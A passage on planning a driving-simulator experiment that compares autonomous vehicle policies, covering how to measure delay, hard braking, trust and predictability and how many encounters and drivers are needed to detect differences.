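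Researchers would measure delay as the extra time the participant needs compared with an empty road. They would count braking as forced if the participant brakes harder than 3 meters per second squared in response to the ego vehicle. They could measure trust by combining participants' safety ratings during the drive with the gap they leave the next time they follow the ego vehicle. To test predictability directly, they could blank the screen at random moments and ask participants whether the ego vehicle is about to go or wait.

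The number of encounters depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the ordinary policy forces a driver to brake hard in 5 percent of encounters, and an increase to 8 percent would matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of encounters needed with each policy is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

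With $p_1=0.05$ and $p_2=0.08$, this gives about 1,055 encounters per policy. Encounters with the same driver resemble one another, so they carry less information than independent ones. If each driver has 20 ordinary encounters per policy and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number is multiplied by $1+19\times0.05=1.95$, to about 2,060 encounters per policy. This would take 103 drivers, about five times as many as in Delft. The same sample could detect a difference in average delay of a quarter of a second, if delays have a standard deviation of 2 seconds.

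Testing rare encounters takes fewer trials because failures are more common in them. With four encounters per driver for each policy, detecting a drop in the collision rate from 25 to 15 percent would take about 285 encounters per policy, and 103 drivers would provide 412. Each driver would then have 48 encounters with the two policies over the two days, plus encounters with other participants.

Such a study would be too small to measure collision rates in ordinary traffic. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 collisions per 10,000 encounters, researchers would need about 235,000 encounters with each policy, even if all of them were independent. Only simulation or a fleet of cars on public roads could supply that many.
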